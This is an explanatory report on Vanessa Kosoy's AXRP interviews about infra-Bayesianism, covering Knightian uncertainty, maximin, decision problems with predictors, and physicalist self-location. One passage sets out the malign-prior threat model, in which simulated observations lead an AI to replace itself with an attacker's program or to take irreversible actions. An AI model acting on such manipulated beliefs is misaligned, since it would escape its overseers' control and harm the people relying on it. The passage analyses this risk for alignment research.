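# Vanessa Kosoy's AXRP interviews on infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism

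## The two interviews and the idea of reasoning with sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act well in a world that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time of the interviews, developed it with Alexander Appel, whom *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) identifies as the user Diffractor. They began publishing the theory in August 2020 as a sequence of online posts. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa) credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and with fleshing out the proofs. Daniel Filan hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where he talks with researchers about their work and how it might reduce the risk that AI causes an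 existential catastrophe. He interviewed Kosoy about the basic theory in March 2021, for episode 5. She returned in April 2022 for episode 14, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, to discuss a later extension that places the agent inside the physical universe.

### When no hypothesis is true

In the standard Bayesian picture, a learning agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, each of which gives a probability to anything the agent might observe. The agent's prior is the weight it puts on each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. As it makes observations, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. Nearly all the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, also assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Kosoy told Filan that this assumption fails in the real world, which is much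 more complex than any model could capture. This situation is called non-realizability.

If an agent's prior gives the truth any weight, its predictions converge on what actually happens, by Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem. If the truth has no weight, the theorem doesn't apply, and the result depends on luck. Brittany Gelb's introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the range of outcomes with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, the agent gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). With a real biased coin, that number converges to the bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best the agent's hypotheses allow. The agent does badly when the sequence is one head, then two tails, four heads, eight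 tails and so on. Its predictions never settle on anything useful, because at the end of each run it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side.

Kosoy allowed one exception, which is that some guarantees still hold without realizability if the environment is ergodic. She explained this loosely as everything converging to a stationary probability distribution. The best result of this kind that she and Diffractor found for Bayesian inference, by Shalizi, relies on such an assumption. She doesn't think this helps much. Physical systems do reach a stationary state at thermodynamic equilibrium, but for the universe as a whole that means heat death, and everything of interest happens before then.

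Kosoy said that however many hypotheses an agent holds, they will always leave out at least one thing, the agent itself. She gave Filan two arguments for this. The first is the paradox that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of your own choice, because you might listen to it and do the opposite. The second is that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent does, which makes the agent too big to fit into its own hypothesis space.

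Neither argument is conclusive. A reflective oracle is a known way to avoid the paradox. It is an idealized device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it, and it randomizes wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Kosoy brought it up herself but called it fragile, because agents that use it to model each other must agree beforehand on the same oracle. On the computational argument, a commenter under Gelb's essay pointed out that learning need not involve simulating. For example, an unknown function might report either the largest clique in a graph (the largest group of points all joined to one another) or the largest group with no joins. Both are intractable to compute in general, yet a learner can identify which function it faces with a single query on a fully connected graph. The person who replied conceded the point but called it mostly immaterial,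 because nobody could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That seems right, and it makes the size of the world a better argument for non-realizability than self-reference.

Kosoy is interested in this because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. She wants algorithms with provable guarantees, and a proof of good behaviour is worth little if it assumes that the AI's hypotheses include the true description of the world. She sees the same obstacle behind several other puzzles: agents that are part of the world they model, agents that improve themselves, agents that model one another, and decision problems such as Newcomb's, in which the environment contains a predictor of the agent.

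### A set in place of a distribution

Her remedy comes from imprecise probability, a body of work that decision theorists and economists already used and that Kosoy, by her own account, had only vaguely heard of when she had the idea. A hypothesis no longer has to be one probability distribution. It can be a closed convex set of them, which the literature calls a credal set. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means that it includes its own boundary. (One listener, a humanities major, paused the first episode at 28 minutes to look the word up. Filan wrote back that if P and Q are in a convex set, so is 0.1P + 0.9Q.)

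The simplest example Kosoy gave Filan has two possible outcomes, so a distribution is one number and the credal set is an interval, say from 0.3 to 0.45. An agent with this hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about the outcome, meaning it assigns no single probability to it. This differs from having a best guess of 0.375 with little confidence in it, and the difference matters when the agent has to act.

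The agent chooses its policy by the maximin rule. It finds the lowest expected utility each available policy has under any distribution in the set, then picks the policy for which this value is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary adversary who selects the distribution Murphy. If a ticket pays $1 when the event happens, its expected value is between 30 and 45 cents, so a maximin agent will buy it for up to 30 cents, sell it for 45 cents or more, and do nothing at prices in between. An agent that assigned the event a single probability of 0.375 would buy or sell at every price except 37.5 cents.

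Kosoy's running example of a richer world is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even bit is 0 and the odd bits could be anything. (She swaps "even" and "odd" partway through her answer, which doesn't affect the example.) The corresponding credal set contains every distribution over sequences that gives probability one to the even bits all being 0, so the agent assumes nothing about the odd bits. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin flips, in others they are the digits of pi, and in others they form a sequence that no computer could produce.

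It still has to find out which such commitment is correct, and here the theory remains close to ordinary Bayesianism. Filan suggested some rivals: the even bits are all 1, or they alternate, or they are all 0 until the trillionth. Each of these is a credal set, and the agent holds an ordinary prior over the sets. If the hypotheses are sets C₁, C₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …, and U is the agent's utility, then the value of a policy π is

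V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (the minimum, over P in Cᵢ, of the expected utility of π under P).

So the agent averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst within each one. Kosoy's hope is that when the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. (Revising such beliefs on evidence takes a more general object than a credal set.)

### Why not just average over the set?

In both interviews, Filan raised the obvious objection by asking why a Bayesian who doesn't know which distribution in the set is right shouldn't just put a prior over the whole set and average to get a single distribution.

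Kosoy answered in 2021 that an average is itself one precise prediction. Averaging over everything the odd bits might do gives a definite probability for each odd bit, which the hypothesis was meant to avoid. The agent must also be able to compute the averaged distribution, so it is certain that the whole world, including the odd bits, is computationally simple. "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity," she told Filan. The credal set doesn't commit the agent to that belief about the odd bits.

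In 2022 she added a technical worry, that it is unclear what averaging over a set means when the space has infinitely many dimensions. She then restated the main point in terms of guarantees. A Bayesian guarantee requires the truth to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, meaning that any event with probability zero under the prior must also have probability zero in reality. Filan gave the example of an averaged agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when in fact a third of them are 1. In the long run the agent sees a frequency to which it had given probability zero, so its guarantee no longer applies. The maximin agent is guaranteed, in any environment in the set, at least the expected utility it computed for the worst one.

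Gelb illustrates this with a bet. An opponent called Omega has two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, accepts because the bet looks fair under his single distribution. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses about 48 cents a round on average (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1). An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question declines, because any bet has a negative worst case.

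In reply to Filan's case, Kosoy made the stronger claim that odd bits which no hypothesis describes correctly will also stop a Bayesian from learning about the even bits, even if one of its hypotheses has those exactly right. A small calculation, with numbers invented for this report, helps to test this claim.

| | Probability that an even bit is 0 | Probability that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
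| Truth | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| H1 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| H2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

H1 is exactly right about the even bits and H2 is wrong about them, but H2 has the smaller error on the odd bits. Bayesian updating compares the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to everything observed. On average, H1 gains 0.020 nats (units of natural logarithm) per even bit and H2 gains 0.047 per odd bit, a net gain for H2 of about 0.027 per pair. After 300 pairs, the typical odds are roughly 3,300 to 1 in favour of H2, and the agent is almost sure, wrongly, that the even bits are fair coin flips. Chance would still leave H1 ahead in about one run in twenty, but H2's lead grows without limit, so the effect Kosoy described is real.

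It also depends on how the prior is built. If both hypotheses give the odd bits the same probabilities, whether or not those are correct, the odd bits cancel out and H1 is favored by about 420 to 1 after 300 pairs. Filan's own case, with fair coin flips on the odd days, is harmless in this way as long as every hypothesis shares that assumption. Adding a third hypothesis that combines 0.6 with 0.4 would also fix the problem, since it would predict better than both others.

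A rich enough prior provides fixes like that automatically. Solomonoff induction, the classic idealized Bayesian predictor, mixes all the predictors that a computer can approximate from below and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) showed that the normalized version of Solomonoff induction learns any computable pattern inside an otherwise unstructured sequence, while the unnormalized version can fail to learn very simple ones. So Kosoy's claim was already too broad when she made it. The learning may be slow, though. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) found that for some patterns the total error on the patterned bits grows slowly but without limit. The sum of squared errors stays finite, but their bound on it is exponential in the length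 of the program for the pattern.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, handles probabilities as well as bits that a rule fixes outright, including intervals like Kosoy's 0.3 to 0.45. If a partial model puts computable upper and lower limits on the next bit's probability, the predictions of a single mixture almost surely approach the permitted interval, whatever the rest of the sequence does. The proof uses the same cancellation as the toy example. Kusum constructs a comparison hypothesis that follows the partial model wherever that model makes a prediction and copies the mixture's forecasts everywhere else, so only the bits the model covers affect the score. The reflective oracle ensures that this hypothesis, which copies the mixture, is also one of the hypotheses being mixed.

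These results remove much of the case against averaging for prediction, but only for predictors that no one can run. Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable, and Kusum's requires the oracle. In a comment under the introduction to the sequence, Kosoy has argued that a cut-down Solomonoff inductor, one that could exist inside the universe, would have to falsely assume that the universe is both simple and easy to compute. Her alternative needs only some properties of the universe to be simple and easy to compute. An agent with limited computing power, and a prior that covers correspondingly few hypotheses, could therefore still fail in the way the table shows. Good forecasts of the even bits would not have protected Bob either, because he lost money through how he acted on his forecasts.

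### Why the worst case?

Refusing to average doesn't by itself require maximin, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a summary of the sequence that he posted under the Diffractor and Vanessa introduction. He credited episode 5 with finally making the sequence clear to him. He noted that human risk aversion looks quite different from maximin, and he suspected that reasoning from the best case instead of the worst case would give the same results if other parts of the theory were adjusted to match.

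Kosoy replied that using the worst case provides a guarantee. If the agent can learn its class of hypotheses and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run the agent gets at least the expected utility that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. For example, at a price of 35 cents, the ticket's expected profit lies between a loss of 5 cents and a gain of 10. An agent that goes by the best case or the midpoint buys it, and if the true probability is 0.3, loses 5 cents a ticket on average. Only the minimum is a lower bound on expected profit for every probability in the set. Kosoy also cited a theorem, unpublished at the time, that virtually any guarantee one might want can take this form.

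This settles the matter for someone who wants a floor. It is less clear that an agent should always want one, since a floor can be very low. Another commenter observed that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and that he doesn't choose his policies with that in mind. Kosoy answered that a hypothesis in the prior can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent will learn it, so pessimism applies only to what the agent cannot learn. Appel made a similar point about odd-numbered bits that seem to lean slightly towards 1. Some hypothesis in the prior will predict the lean, and a sensible policy is to bet on it occasionally and stop if the bets keep losing.

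Appel used a meteor to explain another consequence of the formula for V(π). In his example, 5% of the prior goes to a hypothesis under which anything may happen, including a meteor that kills the agent whatever it does. The worst case under that hypothesis is equally bad for every policy, so it adds the same amount to every V(π) and doesn't affect the choice of policy. A sceptic objected that a doomed agent might still prefer some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes. Appel agreed that an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes, but thought that one giving the hypothesis only 5% might call its parents.

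## Updating on evidence and playing against a predictor

In the formula for V(π), the agent chooses its whole policy before it observes anything, and credal sets are enough for that. A learner would rather update its beliefs as evidence comes in and then choose again. Kosoy told Filan that the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set, breaks dynamic consistency. After seeing the evidence, the agent may no longer prefer what it had planned to do in that case.

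### What a separate update throws away

Diffractor and Vanessa show the failure with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. COPY pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 after tails whatever the agent says, but after heads it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is right in COPY and harmless in REVERSE HEADS, so the only open question is what to say after heads. These are the expected payoffs before the coin lands:

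| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to say "tails", and then the coin comes up heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent with the same two environments, minus the tails branch. Saying "heads" now yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" yields the opposite. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer cares which it says. A reader of the post noticed that the problem gets worse if "heads" after heads yields 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. The best plan is still "tails" (a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3), but the updated agent strictly prefers "heads" (0.1 against 0).

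A maximin plan can offset a low reward after one outcome with a high reward after another. Saying "tails" after heads gets no reward in COPY, but the agent could accept this because its reward in COPY would have been high after tails. The separate update leaves out the reward after tails.

Kosoy and Appel's repair replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1. It covers only what is still possible, and its total is the probability of the evidence in that environment. The number b is the expected utility carried over from the branches that did not happen. The value of a choice under a pair is its payoff weighted by m, plus b, and the agent judges each choice by its lowest value over all the pairs. After heads, m has a total of 0.5 in both environments, while b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.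 "Heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These are the numbers in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The update needs b as well as an unnormalized m. Without b, if one distribution had given the evidence a probability of 1%, its total would shrink to 0.01, and with payoffs between 0 and 1 it would nearly always give the lowest expected payoff. The agent would then plan for the explanation that the evidence had most discredited. Adding b restores the payoff that distribution expected from the outcomes the evidence ruled out, which had the other 99% of the probability.

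Kosoy and Appel's *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), the technical post behind this part of the interview, proves that the repaired rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that if the agent prefers one of two continuations after updating, it also preferred that one beforehand. Kosoy pointed out to Filan an odd feature of the rule, which is that the right update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the other branches. Suppose the agent has the bad habit of saying "heads" after tails. COPY then carries over nothing, so after heads the worst case is 0 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads". This reverses which answer is favoured, although the evidence and the two environments are the same.

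The reader with the 0.1 example also asked why the earlier self should be right and the indifferent later self wrong. Kosoy answered that one can ask the same of Bayes' rule, which also ties today's beliefs to yesterday's. Her guarantees are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm meant to meet them has to stay consistent with it. She added that a past self may sometimes have reason to trust the later self's reasoning over its own. This is a good answer for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't show that a person who made no plan is irrational to be indifferent when the coin comes up heads.

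Kosoy finds another description of the same objects more elegant. A probability distribution can be treated as a functional, a rule that turns any payoff function into an expected value. This rule is linear, so a half-and-half mixture of two bets is worth the average of their values. An infradistribution is also a functional, but it only has to be monotonic, meaning that better payoffs never get a lower value, and concave, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. For the event whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45, a $1 ticket on the event is worth 30 cents and a $1 ticket against it is worth 55 cents, an average of 42.5 cents. Half of each ticket pays 50 cents for certain. The gain from mixing reflects the agent's aversion to risk. Legendre–Fenchel duality translates between these functionals and sets of pairs.

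The update rule was less new than it sounded in the 2021 interview. In episode 14 (2022), Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that the decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, expressed as partial orders over policies. She still claimed that the language of pairs and concave functionals, the link to reinforcement learning, and the application to problems with predictors were new.

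### An opponent who knows what you will do

In Newcomb's problem, Omega, a being that can simulate the agent, offers the agent either one closed box or that box plus a second containing $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and left the box empty otherwise. Causal decision theory, which compares actions only by their effects, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Agents that follow it leave with $1,000, while agents that take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000.

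Kosoy regards this as another case of non-realizability, because an agent that Omega can simulate cannot simulate Omega. A hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes which observations follow which actions, and it cannot directly express that Omega's prediction will match the agent's choice. So the agent's hypothesis lets Omega predict anything. By itself, this would make the agent wrongly choose two-boxing, because the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Kosoy therefore adds a rule that if the agent's action ever proves a prediction false, the agent enters a state of infinite utility. The posts call this the Nirvana trick.

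| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | ∞ (instead of $0) | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ (instead of $1,001,000) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Infinite utility is never the worst case, so the minimum always falls on a correct prediction, and the agent takes one box. Omega doesn't make mistakes, so the agent never reaches the infinite state and its experience never contradicts the hypothesis.

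Counterfactual mugging needs both the trick and the new update rule. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, b is 500,000 if Omega predicted payment and 0 if it predicted refusal. Paying would falsify a prediction of refusal, so its worst case is −50 + 500,000 = 499,950. Refusing would falsify a prediction of payment, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore pays. An agent that drops b refuses, because it compares a loss of $50 (or $100 after normalizing) with no loss.

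Filan said that infinite utility "seems like kind of a hack". The theorist inserts a reward for something that never happens in order to get the desired answer. Kosoy's alternative uses an infra-Bayesian model of how the world changes from step to step, in which every step has a set of distributions over what comes next. After a false prediction, that set can be empty, meaning that nothing can follow because the situation is a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so nobody has to add the infinite reward by hand. In a later note under the Diffractor and Vanessa introduction, Appel wrote that the trick "pops straight out" once the mathematics is in its most elegant form.

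This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but the infinite values can still cause problems. V(π) is a weighted average over hypotheses, so an infinite value in any of them makes the whole average infinite. Suppose an agent gives one millionth of its prior to the hypothesis that Omega will certainly predict one-boxing. The agent would take both boxes, because doing so would contradict that hypothesis and yield infinite value. To prevent this, every hypothesis must allow at least one outcome without a contradiction for each policy. The hypothesis that Omega might predict anything meets this condition, since one of the possible predictions is always right. Random choice causes a similar problem, because an agent that tosses its own coin has some chance of falsifying any prediction. The posts therefore allow only deterministic policies and treat a randomizing device as part of the environment,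 where Omega may be able to predict it.

None of this favours worst-case over best-case reasoning. Appel remarked that an agent that assumed the best would need the opposite trick, in which a false prediction sends it to hell. In Newcomb's problem, the best case would then be $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, as before. Shah was right to suspect that the predictor problems don't depend on pessimism, so the argument for maximin has to rest on the guarantees.

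### When nothing tests the prediction

Filan's hardest case was a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent sees whether the large box is full before it chooses, and Omega fills that box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. An agent that would do so gets $1,000,000 if Omega predicts accurately. But the agent's hypothesis also allows Omega to predict, wrongly, that it would take both. The large box is then empty and the agent takes the $1,000. It never sees a full box, so it can't prove Omega wrong. One-boxing and two-boxing therefore both have a worst case of $1,000, and the theory gives the agent no reason to prefer one-boxing.

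This problem violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, which requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. More exactly, if two policies differ only in situations that a given distribution rules out, then that distribution must be possible under both policies or under neither. The outcome in which the box is empty and the agent takes $1,000 is possible for a two-boxer. A one-boxer would act differently only in front of a full box, which never appears in that outcome. Pseudocausality therefore requires the outcome to be possible for the one-boxer too, but Omega's accuracy rules it out.

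The difficulty disappears if the rule is reversed, so that Omega fills the box when it predicts that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it *empty*. An agent with that policy falsifies the opposite prediction as soon as it finds an empty box. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* explains that, in general, the theory works when the agent must make a bad situation worse to stop it from arising, as with the empty box, but fails with a perfect predictor when the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about.

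Kosoy suggested that one might accept pseudocausality as a condition for a problem to be fair. Some such condition is necessary, since for any agent one can invent an Omega that punishes exactly that kind. As she recounted it, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that outcomes may depend on what the agent does but not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Her condition lets the environment punish the agent for what it will do, or would have done in a branch with nonzero probability, but not for what it would do in a branch with zero probability. She wasn't sure that this was good enough.

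There are reasons to doubt that pseudocausality separates fair problems from unfair ones. The problems it excludes include ordinary ones about trust. In Derek Parfit's example, a driver rescues a stranded hitchhiker only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him once they reach town, so someone he distrusts never gets the chance to prove him wrong. A lender is in much the same position. The boundary is also in a strange place, because a problem counts as fair if Omega errs once in a billion games but unfair if it never errs, though the stakes are almost identical. Pseudocausality seems to measure how far an agent's own actions can test a prediction, rather than fairness.

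Kosoy described two ways around the condition. One gives the situations that never happen an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Even an infinitesimal chance of infinite utility keeps a wrong prediction from being the worst case. This works, but she said it complicates the mathematics a lot.

The other way is to add noise. Suppose the large box is full with probability 0.01 even when Omega predicts that the agent would take both. If Omega wrongly predicts that a one-boxer would take both, there is a 1% chance that the agent sees a full box and proves Omega wrong, which makes the wrong prediction infinitely good for the agent. The worst case for one-boxing is again a correct prediction, worth $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

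The result depends on the size of the reward for a false prediction. The posts also describe a finite version of the trick, in which the agent receives the best ordinary reward from then on. If that reward lasted for only one round of this game, it would be worth $1,001,000, and the two policies would tie at $11,000. One-boxing would regain its full value only if a false prediction were worth about $100 million. A patient agent may accumulate that much in a long game, but *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* notes that the finite version still fails when the test is very improbable or very far off.

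Omega may not be noisy, so Kosoy proposed that the agent add the noise itself by sometimes taking an action it didn't intend. Filan didn't see how this could help, because if Omega expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the large box empty, and acting randomly in front of an empty box doesn't test anything. Kosoy replied with a more exact model, in which Omega predicts the action the agent *intends*. A biased coin then either leaves that action alone or flips it (the logical operation XOR), and Omega fills the box according to the result. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent intends to take both boxes and the coin flips the action, Omega expects the agent to take one box and fills the large box. But the agent intended to take one box, so the flip makes it take both, which contradicts the prediction.

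Filan accepted this. With a 1% chance of a flip, and an agent that takes the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty, intending to one-box yields $990,010 on average, and intending to two-box yields $10,990. But this works only if Omega takes the flip into account when it fills the box. If Omega acts on the intention alone and the flip happens only once the agent is in the room, Filan's objection stands. Kosoy partly defended the noise by saying that learning algorithms need random exploration anyway, but she called both repairs "a little hacky" and knew of no deep philosophical justification for the noise.

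### What the agent is guaranteed

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before any evidence came in. Filan asked whether the agent follows UDT in every pseudocausal environment. Kosoy said yes, provided that the agent plays a finite decision problem repeatedly, its prior includes the relevant hypothesis, and the problem is pseudocausal. The agent's payoff will then converge to that of the policy with the highest prior expected utility, given that the predictor is right.

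The theorem in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* is narrower than this. It shows that an agent chooses the same policy as UDT if it already has the right hypothesis about a policy-dependent environment. The post calls its analysis of the standard problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent has that hypothesis. It says the more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the hypothesis from repeated play.

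Kosoy also overstated the case when she told Filan that UDT "was not formally mathematically defined until infra-Bayesianism". In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published a formal model of UDT in which an agent with a halting oracle, an idealized device that can determine whether any program ever stops, looks for proofs about what each of its actions would lead to. Benja Fallenstein later gave a version in provability logic. In both, the agent is given a complete mathematical description of the decision problem. Kosoy and Appel added a way to state such problems as hypotheses that a reinforcement learner might acquire from experience. In 2022 Kosoy said more carefully that the behaviour is "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT.

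Near the end of the first interview, Filan asked whether a listener who converts to infra-Bayesianism at 40 should minimize over everything that might have happened since birth, or only since the conversion. Kosoy hadn't considered the question, but her first thought was that converts should choose the policy with the highest prior expected utility, as if they had been infra-Bayesians from birth but for some reason had acted differently until now. The update rule already works this way, since it takes past behaviour as given, just as it did for the agent with the habit of saying "heads" after tails. Filan asked whether the convert would then do as well as anyone could after 40 years of foolish choices. She thought so, except that the convert couldn't undo anything irreversible they had already done. Learning theory's guarantees usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

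## Locating the agent inside a physical universe

An infra-Bayesian agent can play well against Omega without modeling itself as part of the world. It receives observations and sends out actions, and its hypotheses describe only how the observations depend on the actions. Kosoy calls this a Cartesian agent. In episode 14 she told Filan that the model ignores the fact that somebody built the agent and that somebody could alter or destroy it. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about the world without assuming a boundary between the world and itself. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) attempts to solve it.

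### What is wrong with a private point of view

A Cartesian agent can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. The laws describe quantum fields or particles, but the agent needs to know what its camera will show. It therefore also needs a bridge rule to translate between the physics and its own observations and actions. The physics may be short and elegant, but Kosoy called the translation "something monstrous". The agent's prior follows Occam's razor, favouring simple hypotheses because the world is supposed to follow simple laws, but the true hypothesis isn't simple once it includes the bridge rule.

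Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over the agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in the agent's own terms. The agent could therefore adopt the hypothesis that ordinary physics applies until the pixels go black and that the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) then changes. This hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, and it fits everything the agent has seen so far equally well. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because a law of nature that mentions one particular camera is absurdly contrived.

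A Cartesian agent also can't ask where it came from, because it takes its own existence as given and so has nothing to explain. People, by contrast, accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they then use it to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that the extra bits in a bridge rule can hurt practical learners much more than they hurt Solomonoff induction, which makes up for a thousand extra bits after a modest number of mistakes. For example, an agent that has to guess an n-digit binary password needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, although the password adds only n bits to the hypothesis. Even a small number of mistakes can be too many if one of them is disastrous.

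The malign-prior argument, which Kosoy credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how that could happen. Intelligent beings in another universe, with simple laws, want to influence ours and work out that we are building a powerful AI. They simulate what the AI would observe and write the result somewhere that is easy to specify in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI can then explain its observations either by our universe with a very long bridge rule or by their universe with a short rule for reading the spins. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the AI favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

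The simulators then control what the AI expects. They can keep its predictions accurate until a moment they choose, then make it expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they designed and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the prediction proves false, the AI has already replaced itself. Filan added a variant in which the AI expects terrible consequences if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never does and never learns that the prediction was false. Kosoy thought an AI that only made forecasts would also be vulnerable, because the simulators could pick a forecast that leads people to do something irreversible.

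The 100 bits are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real saving. The argument also depends on there being beings who are able and willing to mount the attack. Kosoy admitted that it sounds absurd, but found it more convincing the more she thought about it. The towel example shows a similar problem without any attackers, since in both cases the agent gives too much weight to whatever is simple from its own point of view.

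She added the caveat that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism by themselves, as one more hypothesis in their prior. AIXI, the standard idealized agent built on Solomonoff induction, can't do this, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so its code is infinitely long. But an agent with access to a computer might find that the computer can run a short version of its code. Her toy example is AIXI with a computer that contains a halting oracle. This kind of agent would escape some of these problems, though she still saw advantages in starting out as a physicalist. If she is right, the theory may matter more for working out what agents will end up believing than for designing them.

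### Which programs is the universe running?

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical universes, which can be described in any terms, and a joint belief about which of them is real and what every program outputs. It has no bridge rule. The agent can be unsure what a program outputs, just as a person can be unsure of the result of a long multiplication. Filan asked about programs that never stop and so have no output. Kosoy said that the model assigns them one anyway, and that this is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

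The agent's belief has to connect programs with physics. When you run a program on your computer, the number on the screen is the program's output, so knowing one tells you the other. The agent starts with many hypotheses about such connections and uses evidence to narrow them down.

The bridge transform uses these connections to work out which programs a universe is running. It compares how the universe would look if a program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If there is no difference, there is no evidence that the program is running. If the two sets of possible universes don't overlap, the program is certainly running. The comparison is meaningful only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. In a comment under the post, Kosoy explained that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always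 running.

An agent that knows its own source code can use the same test to find itself. The code is a program that takes the history of the agent's observations and actions and returns its next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers whether its program would respond to one by raising its left hand or its right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, then the universe is running the agent's program with a red room as input, which is what it means for the agent to see a red room.

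The test can also give a partial answer. In this example, with numbers invented for this report, the universe has two possible states, x and y, and the agent's choice in the red room affects their probabilities:

| Choice on seeing a red room | State x | State y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The overlap adds up to 0.4, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6. A universe that records the agent's choice 60% of the time, and otherwise yields x or y with equal probability, would produce these numbers.

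Definition 1.1 of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the same result. Under this definition, any account of which programs are running must still fit the original belief after you change the program's output in any way and discard the cases where the physical universe had already fixed a different output. Cases where the program isn't running are never discarded, because nothing physical fixes its output. Changing the output to "left" in all of them limits the probability of those in state x to 0.8, and changing it to "right" limits it to 0.2, so it can be at most 0.2. The same limit applies to state y, which makes 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that in general, for a program with two outputs, the greatest probability that it isn't running is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.6).

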